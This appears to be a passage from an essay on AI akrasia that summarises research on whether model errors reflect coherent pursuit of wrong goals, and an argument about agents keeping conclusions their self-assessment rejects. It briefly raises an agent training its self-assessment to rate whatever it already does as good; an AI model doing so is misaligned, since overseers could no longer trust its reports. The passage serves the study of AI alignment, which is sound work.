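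Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether more capable models fail more consistently. They divided a model's error into *bias*, which is what its attempts have in common, and *variance*, which is how much they differ from one another:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 24. A model that always answers 48 has a squared bias of 24² = 576 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 0 half the time and 48 the other half is right on average, but it has a variance of 576 and an incoherence of 1. The two models have the same total error, but only the first model's errors resemble steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

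The researchers tested models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and AI safety questions, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

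Model size had a less uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

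These results don't mean that larger models behave more erratically overall, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and total error fell. If a model's error drops from 10 to 4 and its variance from 5 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though its answers vary less. Combining several attempts also reduced variance, as expected from statistical theory, and larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in most models. Omohundro could therefore fairly say that there are already signs of how to fix the problem. But an agent acting in the world often can't combine several attempts, because it can't undo the first.

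Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That conclusion is limited in scope because all their main tasks had clear targets, and they believe the training goals were not badly misspecified. They warn that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

The measure is also a poor test for akrasia. A model that calculated 24 and wrote 48 every time would count as perfectly coherent, while one that was guessing would count as incoherent. Most variance of this kind is probably error. It counts against the idea that an AI tirelessly pursues one goal, but it doesn't show that the AI judged one thing best and did another.

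### Keeping a belief that one's own assessment rejects

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines Omohundro's third assumption, that the agent will repair the right side of the conflict. An agent is *epistemically akratic* when it believes something while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief. This conflict is between two beliefs, whereas Sam's is between a judgement and an action. Agolli points out that a model that drops its answer because a user objects isn't epistemically akratic by this definition, since it no longer holds the original belief.

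In Agolli's main example, an AI agent examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but can't point to an error. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that a rule forcing a self-correcting agent to give up its conclusion in this situation can make the agent worse, even though giving it up seems obviously right.

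Suppose there are 1,000 such warnings, and 900 of them are right. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving one up scores 0. Always deferring scores 0, and never deferring scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose the agent also has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

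The self-assessment can't detect this signal, but it draws on some separate evidence, such as the result of an imperfect check. In Agolli's example, it judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, the self-assessment approves 39, of which 38 are sound, and rejects 101, of which 57 are sound.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
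|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer to the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never defer | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Follow the internal signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Follow the signal, but let the self-assessment veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

An assessment that is right 92% of the time is wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because a veto matters only when the assessment and the signal disagree, and the signal is usually right about which conclusions are sound. The assessment is still useful, because 44 in 101 of the conclusions it rejects are unsound, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. The agent therefore does well to check the rejected conclusions before reporting them.

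Agolli chose these numbers to show that such a case is possible, and says that nobody has shown that any current system fits this description. Agolli cites suggestive evidence from a study by Orgad and colleagues, in which a classifier reading one model's internal activity separated its correct answers from its errors better than the model's own assessment did, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But that study measured whether answers were correct, and Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, as well as an agent that uses the signal when deciding what to keep.

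The argument extends to machines what Arpaly said about Emily, whose restlessness responded to good reasons that her deliberation had missed. It also exposes a gap in Omohundro's argument. An agent that removes every conflict might do so by suppressing the side that reflects better information, or by training its self-assessment to rate whatever it already does as good. With the triangle, the explicit calculation was right and the influence it couldn't control was wrong, while in Agolli's example the reverse is true. The agent couldn't tell from the conflict alone which case it was in.
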